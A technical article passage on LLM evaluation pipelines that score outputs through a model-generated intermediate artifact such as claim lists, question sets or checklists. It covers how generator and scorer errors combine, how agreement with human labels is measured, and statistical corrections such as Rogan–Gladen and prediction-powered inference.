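# Evaluation pipelines that score a model-generated intermediate artifact

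## What it means to score an output through a generated artifact

Language models produce far more text than people can check by hand, so developers and evaluators often use another model to check it. In the simplest setup, a large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, reads the text and grades it or compares it with other outputs. Many evaluations add a step before scoring, in which a model writes an intermediate artifact about the output or the task, such as a list of questions or a checklist. A second step then turns the artifact into a score. A wrong score can therefore come from a bad artifact or from a fault in the step that used it.

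Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, illustrate the idea with a report of a rugby league match. In a simplified version of their example, Leeds beat Castleford 26–12 and Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. A model's summary of the report repeats both facts but replaces Moon's name with Kevin Sinfield's.

An LLM judge could read both texts and return a score of 3 out of 5 without generating an intermediate artifact. This is direct scoring, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the judge caught the name or just disliked the prose.

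A model can write questions from the summary, such as whom Leeds beat, what the score was, and who scored his first try of the season. A question-answering model then answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the report. The first two pairs of answers match, but for the third the summary gives Sinfield and the report gives Moon, so the summary scores 2/3. Alternatively, a model can split the summary into four claims: Leeds beat Castleford, the score was 26–12, Sinfield scored a try, and it was his first of the season. The report supports two of them, so the summary scores 1/2. A model can also highlight the words "Kevin Sinfield" as a major error, and a rule then subtracts a fixed penalty for each major error.

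Although no model made a mistake in any of these pipelines, the one wrong name lowered the score by a third, by half, or by a fixed amount. Raw scores from different pipelines are therefore not comparable, but researchers can compare how well each pipeline's scores agree with human judgments.

### The pipeline written out

Let $x$ stand for everything the evaluation starts with: the task, the output under test and any source material. A generator $G$ writes the artifact $z$, and a scorer $S$ turns it into a score $s$:

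$$z = G(x), \qquad s = S(z, x)$$

Either the artifact generator or the scorer may receive only part of $x$. Direct scoring uses the same scorer without the artifact, $s = S(x)$, and is the baseline that a pipeline has to beat.

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of LLM judges, uses a more compact formula, $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ maps candidate outputs to a result. It treats rubrics and reference answers as part of the judge's prompt, whether a person or a model wrote them. Giving $z$ its own letter keeps that difference in origin visible. The terms "generator" and "scorer" match those in *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that lets any method of writing checklists use a common scorer. The library also has "refiners", which merge duplicate questions or drop weak ones before scoring. Since a refiner only alters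 the checklist, it is simplest to count it as part of the generator.

The scorer can be a language model that writes text, but it can also be a classifier, a program, or a person. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a generative model extracts the claims and an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, checks them. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), the artifact is itself a program, which a model writes once per search topic and which labels passages as relevant or not when run.

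If the scorer receives only the artifact $z$, nothing that $z$ omits can affect the score. If it also receives the original material, it can compensate for a poor artifact, but it can also ignore a good one.

### What the generator reads

Sorting artifacts by their shape (list, question, highlight) is less useful than sorting them by what the generator had in front of it.

Claims, questions and error spans come from the output under test. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a model-written biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. For a response $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$ such as Wikipedia, the score is the share of facts that the source supports:

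$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines the artifact for highlighted errors as a set of annotations, each with a start, an end, a category and, optionally, a reason. A judge's written rationale is also this kind of artifact, because the judge writes it about an output it has just read.

A generator that reads the output can copy its mistakes, which are then called inherited errors. For example, the question "How many tries had Kevin Sinfield scored before?" presupposes that a false name is correct. Such a generator is also poorly suited to detecting what the output left out. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision and not recall, so a model that states fewer facts may score higher.

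A model can generate a rubric or reference answer from the task alone. In the baseline pipeline of *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge model reads only the user's prompt and writes four to seven questions, each of which a grader can check independently. It is instructed not to answer the prompt or invent details about any candidate. The same model then uses the questions to compare two candidate answers. To produce a reference answer, the generator does the task itself, and the scorer then compares the output with that answer. Because the generator never sees the output being scored, the rubric or reference answer cannot inherit a mistake from it, and can expose omissions. However, the generator must identify what a good answer contains, which for a hard problem may be nearly as difficult as solving it.

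Expected facts come from source documents. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) automates a procedure from the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations. In the original procedure, a human assessor listed "information nuggets", facts that could be marked present or absent in an answer, and then checked each system's answer for them. LLMs do both steps in the automated version. Debate can also draw on documents, with two models arguing for opposite answers and quoting from a text the judge has not read, so the quotations are the judge's only direct view of the evidence.

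Artifacts of the same form can belong to different groups. The rubrics in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) come from scientific and technical documents, and each points to a specific passage, so they have more in common with nuggets than with rubrics that a model writes from the prompt. Zhou and Tan's library includes a "contrastive" generator, which produces responses of varying quality and then writes criteria that separate the good from the bad. The resulting checklist depends on model outputs, but not on the output being scored.

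### Designs that look similar

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, comes with a fixed checklist for grading the replies. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value and targets one expectation, such as factual accuracy or appropriate escalation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench criteria unchanged to Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with search results, and used GPT-4.1 to decide whether each answer met each criterion. Because no model generates the checklist during evaluation, a wrong score may come from a poor criterion or a poor grader, but not from an error in generating the checklist.

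An artifact can be partly human-written and partly model-generated. To save time, Min and colleagues had the model InstructGPT split text into atomic facts, which human annotators then kept or revised. This mixed origin matters when such a list is used as the oracle artifact, the supposedly ideal version.

A judge that returns only a number is the other near relative. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, a benchmark of judges, prompted their LLM judges in four ways:

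- for a number from 0 to 100
- for one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
- for a yes or no on whether the response is good, with the score taken from the probabilities of the two words
- for a preference between the response and one from a fixed model, GPT-4-0314

All four count as direct scoring. In the last one, the judge also sees an extra text written by a model, but that text is a rival answer that isn't assumed to be correct, unlike a reference answer, which the judge uses as the standard. If the judge writes out its reasons before grading and the grade depends on them, the reasons are an artifact.

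### Why add a step

The usual argument for scoring through an artifact is that it makes the scorer's job easier. Deciding whether a long article supports a whole summary takes more skill than deciding whether it supports one short sentence, so a smaller or simpler model might manage only the second task. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this simplification about as far as possible, with a single criterion in the prompt and only "Yes" or "No" allowed as an answer. Zhou and Tan add that yes/no items avoid two known weaknesses of LLM judges, sensitivity to the order of two candidates and the subjectivity of numerical scales. But part of the difficulty moves to the generator, which now has to ask the right questions or split the text without distorting it.

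A single verdict also loses information. Min and colleagues compare two texts, one with two thirds of its facts supported and one with a tenth. A rule that requires every fact to be supported gives both a zero. Splitting the texts into separate facts recovers the difference and shows which facts are unsupported. Wang and colleagues see a similar advantage in their questions and answers, which indicate which words of a summary are inconsistent with the source, and why. Kasner and colleagues make the same case for marking error spans, such as a wrong name, which they consider more explainable and actionable than a number.

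Because the artifact is text, people can check it. A physician who disagrees with a score can find the criterion behind it and overrule that one item. This only works if the score came from the artifact. A scorer with access to the full output may have graded it some other way, in which case the artifact doesn't explain the score.

Cost is another reason to use a pipeline. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography for people to check atomic facts, so human checking of the 6,500 biographies they later scored automatically would have cost about $26,000. A pipeline is cheaper than human checking but often more expensive than direct scoring by the same model, because each item can need its own request. *Does the Citation Matter?* used 41,180 criteria for 3,474 AI Overviews, with one request per criterion, or nearly twelve per answer. Reusing the artifact recovers some of the saving, and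 Zhou and Tan distinguish checklists that a generator writes for each input from those it writes once for a whole dataset.

### Checking an evaluation against people

Researchers judge an evaluation method by comparing its scores with labels they trust, nearly always human ones. This is called meta-evaluation. A pipeline's realized performance is its agreement with those labels when it runs on the artifacts its generator writes.

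The labels themselves come from a procedure. For each summary, Wang and colleagues had three crowdworkers mark every sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article, took the majority vote per sentence and averaged over sentences. At WMT26, the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation, annotators mark the error spans in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100, so the human standard also comes from a two-step process.

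Human labels contain noise, so no metric can agree with them perfectly, as *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out that studies often compare how well a judge agrees with the pooled label of several raters to how well individual raters agree with one another. Pooling reduces the noise, which gives the judge an easier target than the raters had, so a judge may seem to match human agreement partly because of the pooling.

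When the verdict is a category, such as "consistent" or "inconsistent", the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label. It misleads when one category dominates. If 90 of 100 summaries are consistent, a scorer that always answers "consistent" has an accuracy of 90% and catches nothing. F1 is stricter. For one category, precision is the share of the scorer's positive verdicts that are right, recall is the share of true positives that it finds, and

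$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The lazy scorer has an F1 of 0.95 on "consistent" and 0 on "inconsistent". Macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.47. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses macro-F1 to check its graders because it counts both categories equally, however rare one of them is.

Spans need partial credit, so Kasner and colleagues measure their overlap in characters. If the human marked "Kevin Sinfield" (14 characters) and the model marked "Kevin Sinfield scored" (21), precision is 14/21, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. In the stricter variant, the overlap counts only if the error category matches too.

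Scores on a scale call for correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how close two sets of scores come to a straight line, and a single extreme value can inflate it. Spearman's is Pearson's applied to ranks. Kendall's $\tau$ looks at every pair of items and asks whether the two sets of scores put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in the opposite order and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

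If a pipeline ranks four systems in the same order as humans except for swapping two neighbours, five of the six pairs agree, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.67, while Spearman's coefficient is 0.8. Readers who compare figures across papers therefore have to check which coefficient each paper used.

Ties complicate this, and pipelines produce many of them. A checklist of five unweighted items, for example, allows only six different scores. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) give an example with human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric returns 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and gets one of the fifteen pairs wrong. Another returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and gets six wrong, because it gives different scores to the four items that humans scored equally. Several versions of $\tau$ nevertheless give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78. They propose pairwise accuracy instead, the share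 of pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly scores as tied, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

### Item level and system level

All of these figures depend on what the researcher lines up. At the item level, the question is whether the pipeline agrees with people about single outputs. At the system level, it is whether the pipeline agrees with them about the averages or the ranking of whole systems. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, give the standard definitions for summaries. Let $s_i^j$ be the pipeline's score and $h_i^j$ the human score for system $i$ on input $j$, with $N$ systems and $M$ inputs. Then

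$$r_{\text{system}} = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\left\{\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_j s_i^j,\ \tfrac{1}{M}\sum_j h_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

$$r_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \mathrm{Corr}\left(\left\{\left(s_i^j,\ h_i^j\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

The first formula averages the scores and then correlates them. The second correlates within each input and then averages the correlations. Some studies correlate all $N \times M$ outputs at once, without grouping them, and use the same name for this third statistic.

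Good agreement on individual answers does not guarantee good agreement on system rankings, or vice versa. Gera and colleagues argue that a ranking depends less on how many mistakes a judge makes than on whether those mistakes favour particular systems. Suppose system A gets 70 of 100 answers right and system B gets 60. A scorer that wrongly passes 15 of B's bad answers, and makes no other mistakes, is right on 185 of 200 items, or 92.5%, but it ranks B first, by 75 to 70. A much less accurate scorer that flips a quarter of all verdicts at random would, on average, give A 60 and B 55, and with enough answers it would rank them correctly.

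Someone filtering individual answers before patients read them needs the item level, while someone choosing between two models needs the system level. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* reports agreement on labels separately from agreement on the ranking of retrieval systems. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, the official WMT26 measure averages a segment-level figure with a system-level one. This is convenient for a leaderboard but can hide that a metric is strong at one level and weak at the other.

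System-level figures are also coarse, because studies rarely include many systems. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so each misordered pair lowers $\tau$ by about 0.06. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cautions that with so few systems, the ranking statistic alone cannot distinguish a judge with systematic preferences from one that errs at random.

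## How errors in the two steps combine

Multiplying the accuracies of a pipeline's two steps, the generator and the scorer, usually gives the wrong estimate of the pipeline's accuracy, and it doesn't work at all for scores that average over a list of claims.

### How each step goes wrong

Artifacts go wrong in four main ways, which the rugby summary can illustrate:

- omission: the list of claims leaves out who scored the try
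- distortion: "his first try of the season" becomes "his first try"
- irrelevance: a question asks which sport the teams were playing, which any summary would get right
- inherited error: a question takes for granted that Kevin Sinfield scored

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that a generator can add information that isn't in the text or drop claims that are, including incorrect ones. *MedScore* (2025), which covers medical answers, describes claims split so finely that they lose a condition ("take this if the fever lasts" becomes "take this") and redundant claims that make one fact count several times. Splitting too little also causes errors. In the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model tended to accept an unsplit multi-part claim when the evidence supported only part of it.

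These faults can be rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found that only one misstated the original response and another 13 made no sense without their context. But the claims came from 15 responses on biography, science and geography, and conditional advice is probably harder to split into claims.

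A scorer can accept a false claim, reject a true one, or judge every part correctly but combine the judgments badly. Some scorers can abstain, so the pipeline needs a rule for claims without a verdict. The scorer can make up for some faults in the artifact, for example by ignoring an irrelevant question. Omissions are harder to make up for. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a study of fact-checking, points out that a verifier can keep, demote or rescue a passage that the extraction step selected, but cannot insert one that the extraction step left out.

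### One artifact and one verdict

Suppose each artifact is either good or bad and leads to a single verdict. Let $a$ be the share of good artifacts, $p_{\text{good}}$ the scorer's accuracy when the artifact is good, and $p_{\text{bad}}$ its accuracy when the artifact is bad. By the law of total probability,

$$\text{accuracy} = a \cdot p_{\text{good}} + (1-a) \cdot p_{\text{bad}}$$

With $a = 0.80$, $p_{\text{good}} = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{bad}} = 0.50$, the accuracy is $0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86$. Multiplying $a$ by $p_{\text{good}}$ gives only 0.76, which would be the correct accuracy only if every bad artifact led to a wrong verdict. That is rarely true, because a scorer that learns nothing from the artifact can still guess a yes/no verdict correctly half the time, a scorer that also sees the original text can work around the fault, and many faults are irrelevant to the verdict. On a balanced yes/no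 task, $p_{\text{bad}}$ falls well below one half only if bad artifacts mislead the scorer.

*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, passed human reviews through a chain of models. One step sorted the comments into categories, and a later one decided who was right when a paper's authors disputed a reviewer. On 50 human-annotated papers, the sorting was clean for 89.0% of the words. The later step was wrong on 31.4% of the clean text and 47.5% of the rest. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.67, close to the 66.7% that the benchmark reports as an average over papers. Multiplying the clean share by the later step's accuracy on clean text gives only 0.61.

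Text with a sorting fault accounted for only 15.7% of the later step's errors, so bad sorting was not the main problem there. By the formula, making one more percent of the text clean would add 0.16 points of accuracy, while one more point of accuracy on clean text would add 0.89. The 0.16 is probably too high. The pipeline got 48% of the papers entirely right and 18% entirely wrong, so some papers are harder than others, and a hard paper can cause errors in both steps. Fixing the artifact for such a paper wouldn't raise the scorer to its usual accuracy.

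A single $p_{\text{bad}}$ also averages over faults of very different severity. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests models on insurance claims. It has the same structure as an evaluation pipeline, although it isn't one, because models make intermediate judgments before a final decision. GPT-5.6-Sol's final decision was wrong in 42% of cases where it misjudged the event and its cause, and in 63% of cases where it misjudged whether the contract covered the claimant. Mistakes about the event were the most frequent kind but the less damaging of these two, so the number of faults in an artifact is a poor guide to the harm they do.

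### The break-even point

If direct scoring has accuracy $d$, the pipeline beats it when

$$a > \frac{d - p_{\text{bad}}}{p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}}}$$

For $d = 0.85$ and the values above, at least 78% of the artifacts must be good. If bad artifacts mislead the scorer and $p_{\text{bad}}$ falls to 0.20, that minimum rises to 87%. If the scorer is no better with a good artifact than with none, improving the generator cannot help.

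The share of artifacts that must be good also rises as direct scoring improves. At $d = 0.92$, with $p_{\text{bad}}$ back at 0.50, it is 93%. A generator that helps a weak scorer may therefore do nothing for a strong one. *MiniCheck* (2024) compared fact-checkers with and without splitting each claim into atomic facts, usually two to four. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers, while requiring two to four times as much computation. The paper recommended against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

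*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting claims "explicitly mixed" because splitting can improve accuracy but also introduces noise. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting helps only when the evidence matches each sub-claim and the verdicts on sub-claims are reliable. The format of the artifact also matters. *The Warrant Gap* found that forcing claims into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why, how) lowered accuracy, and that switching to atomic claims recovered most of the loss on short claims.

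### Lists of claims

When the score is an average over a list, mistakes can cancel. Take an answer with ten claims, eight of them true, and a scorer that accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its sensitivity $q_1$, the chance of accepting a true claim, is 0.9, and its specificity $q_0$, the chance of rejecting a false one, is 0.7. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct claims, the expected score is

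$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

This is close to the true 0.80 only because the judge's two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with the same error rates and shows that its raw score is too high when the true share is below 0.75 and too low when it is above. For example, an answer with half its claims true would score 0.60. Errors also partly cancel in practice. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together moved the estimated rate by only 0.04.

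Now suppose the generator leaves out one of the two false claims. The list then has nine claims, eight of them true, and the expected score rises to $(8 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.3)/9 = 0.83$, although the answer hasn't changed.

Evaluators who know the scorer's error rates can undo its part of the damage. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for $\theta$:

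$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the complete list, the Rogan–Gladen correction turns 0.78 into exactly 0.80. For the list with the omission, it turns 0.83 into 0.89, which is the correct share for the nine claims on the list but not for the whole answer. The correction increases the error for the answer because the scorer's tendency to mark true claims as false had partly offset the effect of the generator's omission.

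The correction also fails to account for other faults in the list. If the generator writes each false claim twice, the score is 0.70 and the corrected score is 0.67. If it distorts one true claim into a false one, the score is 0.72 and the corrected score is 0.70. In each case the corrected score is accurate for the list, but the list misrepresents the answer.

Finding such faults requires a trusted list to compare with. *EAVer* (2026), a system for checking long answers, matches each extracted claim to a reference claim and reports an F1 for extraction, which falls when claims are missing or when extra claims have no match. By design, this F1 doesn't measure whether the claims are true, so dropping a false claim lowers it by the same amount as dropping a true one. But if the list has ten claims and eight are true, the share of true claims becomes 0.89 after dropping a false claim and 0.78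 after dropping a true one.

Some pipelines require every part to pass instead of taking an average, as *MiniCheck* did in its splitting experiment. If the scorer judges each part correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it judges all parts correctly with probability $0.95^5 = 0.77$ for five parts and 0.60 for ten. Good outputs are misjudged more often than bad ones. An output with five true parts passes only 77% of the time, but an output with one false part among five fails about 96% of the time, since rejecting any part, even a true one, is enough. If the scorer's errors tend to occur on the same outputs, the 77% rises, reaching 95% when they coincide completely.

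### Noise, bias and rankings

Averaging over many outputs reduces random errors, such as a generator writing different questions on each run or a scorer giving inconsistent verdicts on a borderline claim. The standard error falls as one over the square root of the number of outputs. Averaging does not reduce systematic errors, such as accepting 30% of false claims. If half of a system's claims are true, the scorer above will put the share at 0.60 on average, however many claims it scores. Increasing the number of claims from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error from 0.05 to 0.005, which makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

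A bias that affects all systems equally does less harm to a ranking. If the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity for systems A and B, then

$$p_A - p_B = J(\theta_A - \theta_B), \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that accepts true and false claims equally often. With $J = 0.6$, two systems whose shares of true claims are 0.80 and 0.70 score 0.78 and 0.72, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06 but their order stays the same.

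The ranking of two systems can change if the errors differ between them, and the generator can cause this as easily as the scorer can. Suppose 80% of A's claims and 75% of B's are true, but B puts its false claims in subordinate clauses, and the generator misses half of them. A then scores 0.78 and B scores 0.81, which ranks B above A.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in direct scoring, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.048, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 0.127 lower, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order. On the mathematics questions, $J$ did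 not differ detectably between the two models, yet both judges' scores still showed a clear difference where the true one was 0.003, since even a small difference in bias can distort such a close comparison.

### When both steps share a mistake

Evaluators often use one model as both generator and scorer. If that model has wrongly learned that Sinfield scored the try, it may not write a question about the claim, and may also accept the claim when it comes up. This lowers $p_{\text{bad}}$ in the formula for a single artifact. A team that tested its scorer on another model's bad artifacts might measure $p_{\text{bad}}$ as 0.50 and predict an accuracy of 0.86. If $p_{\text{bad}}$ is only 0.20 on the scorer's own bad artifacts, the actual accuracy is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.85 from direct scoring. Evaluators therefore need to test the two steps together, on the artifacts that the pipeline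 produces.

Using a different model for each step may not help much, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

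Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, so the reference answers were themselves generated. This overrated models weaker than the one that produced the key, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. To see why, suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 100 questions. A weaker model that is also wrong on 18 of those 20, and matches the key's wrong answer 60% of the time, gains about 11 undeserved marks and loses 2 deserved ones. A stronger model that is right on 12 of the 20 loses those 12 marks and gains about 5 by matching the key's wrong answers at the same rate on the other 8.

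The same dependence weakens panels of judges. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average pairwise correlation $\bar\rho$, the panel carries as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges, and adding any number of similar ones could not take the figure past 5. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of this could come from the benchmark, because wherever its label is wrong, all good judges appear to be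 wrong together.

Pairing a frontier model with a much weaker one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But a mixed panel of eleven judges was 91.5% accurate, while the three frontier judges reached 93.3% by majority vote.

Changing the type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with specialised decision models and found that the LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters. These studies all compare models that do the same job, so they make it likely that a generator and a scorer from different companies share blind spots, but they don't measure it.

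Shared errors are also hard to detect from within the pipeline. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that checking for contradictions between verdicts fails when models share an internally consistent error, because the error produces no contradictions. Detecting it requires labels from outside the pipeline.

### Correcting scores with a small human-labelled sample

Much work in 2025 and 2026 combines many cheap model verdicts with a small calibration set, for which there are both human labels and model verdicts. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from this set and insert them into the Rogan–Gladen formula. Their contribution is an honest confidence interval. With $n$ verdicts on new items, and $m_1$ true and $m_0$ false items in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

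$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{RG}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{J^2}$$

Running the judge on more items shrinks only the first term, and a small $J$ inflates every term. For the scorer in the list example, 200 human labels split evenly between true and false claims leave a margin of error of about ±0.08, even if the scorer runs on unlimited claims. Estimating the share directly from 200 human labels on random claims, with no model, gives about ±0.06. According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the corrected score can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers, was good enough to do so, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

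The correction can also break down when labels are scarce. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. The method is practical in better conditions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether two comments made a similar point, across 65,704 pairs. Sensitivity was 0.87 and specificity was 0.97. The correction assumes that both stay constant across the whole set.

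Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't model the judge's errors at all. It starts from the model's average score on the large set, $\hat p_{\text{test}}$. From this it subtracts the model's excess on the calibration set, which is the gap between the model's average there, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$, and the human average, $\bar y_{\text{cal}}$:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \hat p_{\text{test}} - (\hat p_{\text{cal}} - \bar y_{\text{cal}})$$

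A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adds a weighted adjustment:

$$\hat\theta_{PPI++} = \bar y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

Evaluators choose the weight $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. If the judge is useless, this weight goes to zero and the estimate reduces to the human average, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by a number near zero.

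Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with a randomly chosen calibration set, PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that for yes/no labels, a well-tuned PPI++ does as well as any method can in large samples. They then estimated win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as calibration data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen. Intervals from the judge's raw verdicts were narrower, but in three of the six comparisons they never contained the true value.

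Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the calibration set is not a random sample. If the calibration set has a larger share of good outputs than the test set, PPI becomes biased, while Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, confirmed this by changing the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about half to 30% and then 70%. The rival method's estimates moved by 0.14 in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007.

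*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise for when there are few human labels. It estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This makes the estimate vary less, but biases it if the range is wrong. A version that also separates cases by the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

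For a pipeline with an artifact, the choice of formula matters less than what people label. Take many answers like the one in the list example, with 80% true claims and a generator that misses half of the false ones:

| What people label | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 0.83 |
| claims on the generated lists | Rogan–Gladen or PPI | 0.89 |
| whole answers, including claims missing from the lists | PPI | 0.80 |

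Labels on the extracted claims reveal only the scorer's errors. Labels on whole answers capture the combined error of both steps, and PPI can use them to remove the average error without identifying which step caused it. Rogan–Gladen can do the same if the pipeline gives each output a pass or fail, by treating the entire pipeline as one noisy judge. Labelling whole answers takes more work because the annotators have to find the claims themselves. PPI and Rogan–Gladen both correct an average over many outputs and don't change individual verdicts.

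Comparing systems takes even more labels, because a judge's error rates can differ from one model to another. Evaluators using Rogan–Gladen may be tempted to measure those rates once and reuse them for every model. In Fiedler's biology example, this changed the estimated difference from a raw −0.127 to −0.330, further from the true +0.048. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the difference, at +0.149. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, and how much it differs between them, before trusting any corrected comparison. Reuse is even riskier in a pipeline, because the generator adds another way for errors to depend on the system. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to full rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next, a case that most earlier versions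 of PPI exclude.

All of these methods assume that the human label is correct. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object that many items have more than one reasonable rating, and that forcing raters to choose one distorts the standard. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they picked using the usual validation performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for several reasonable ratings. They note that PPI depends on the same kind of label. Claim lists have a similar problem, since two careful annotators may split one answer into different claims and then disagree about what the generator left out.

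## What an ideal artifact shows, and when it is not an upper bound

Human labels on whole answers can correct a pipeline's average score without showing which of its two steps needs improvement. To identify that step, researchers replace one step's output with an ideal version, usually written by people, and run the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

The method is older than LLM judges. A parser works out the grammar of a sentence, but it relies on other programs to split the text into words and label each word's part of speech. *A Unifying Theory of Transition-based and Sequence Labeling Parsing* (2020) compared parsers that used the output of such programs with parsers that used trusted annotations, and called the second result an "empirical upper bound". The trusted annotations raised the share of words linked to the correct parent word by an average of 6.7% for Ancient Greek, 8.5% for English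 and 31.5% for Chinese, which is written without spaces between words. In *SemEval-2021 Task 11* (2021), a competition to extract terms and relations from research papers, the best F1 was 46.4% when systems found the relevant sentences themselves and 78.6% when the organisers supplied them. The systems finished in the same order both times.

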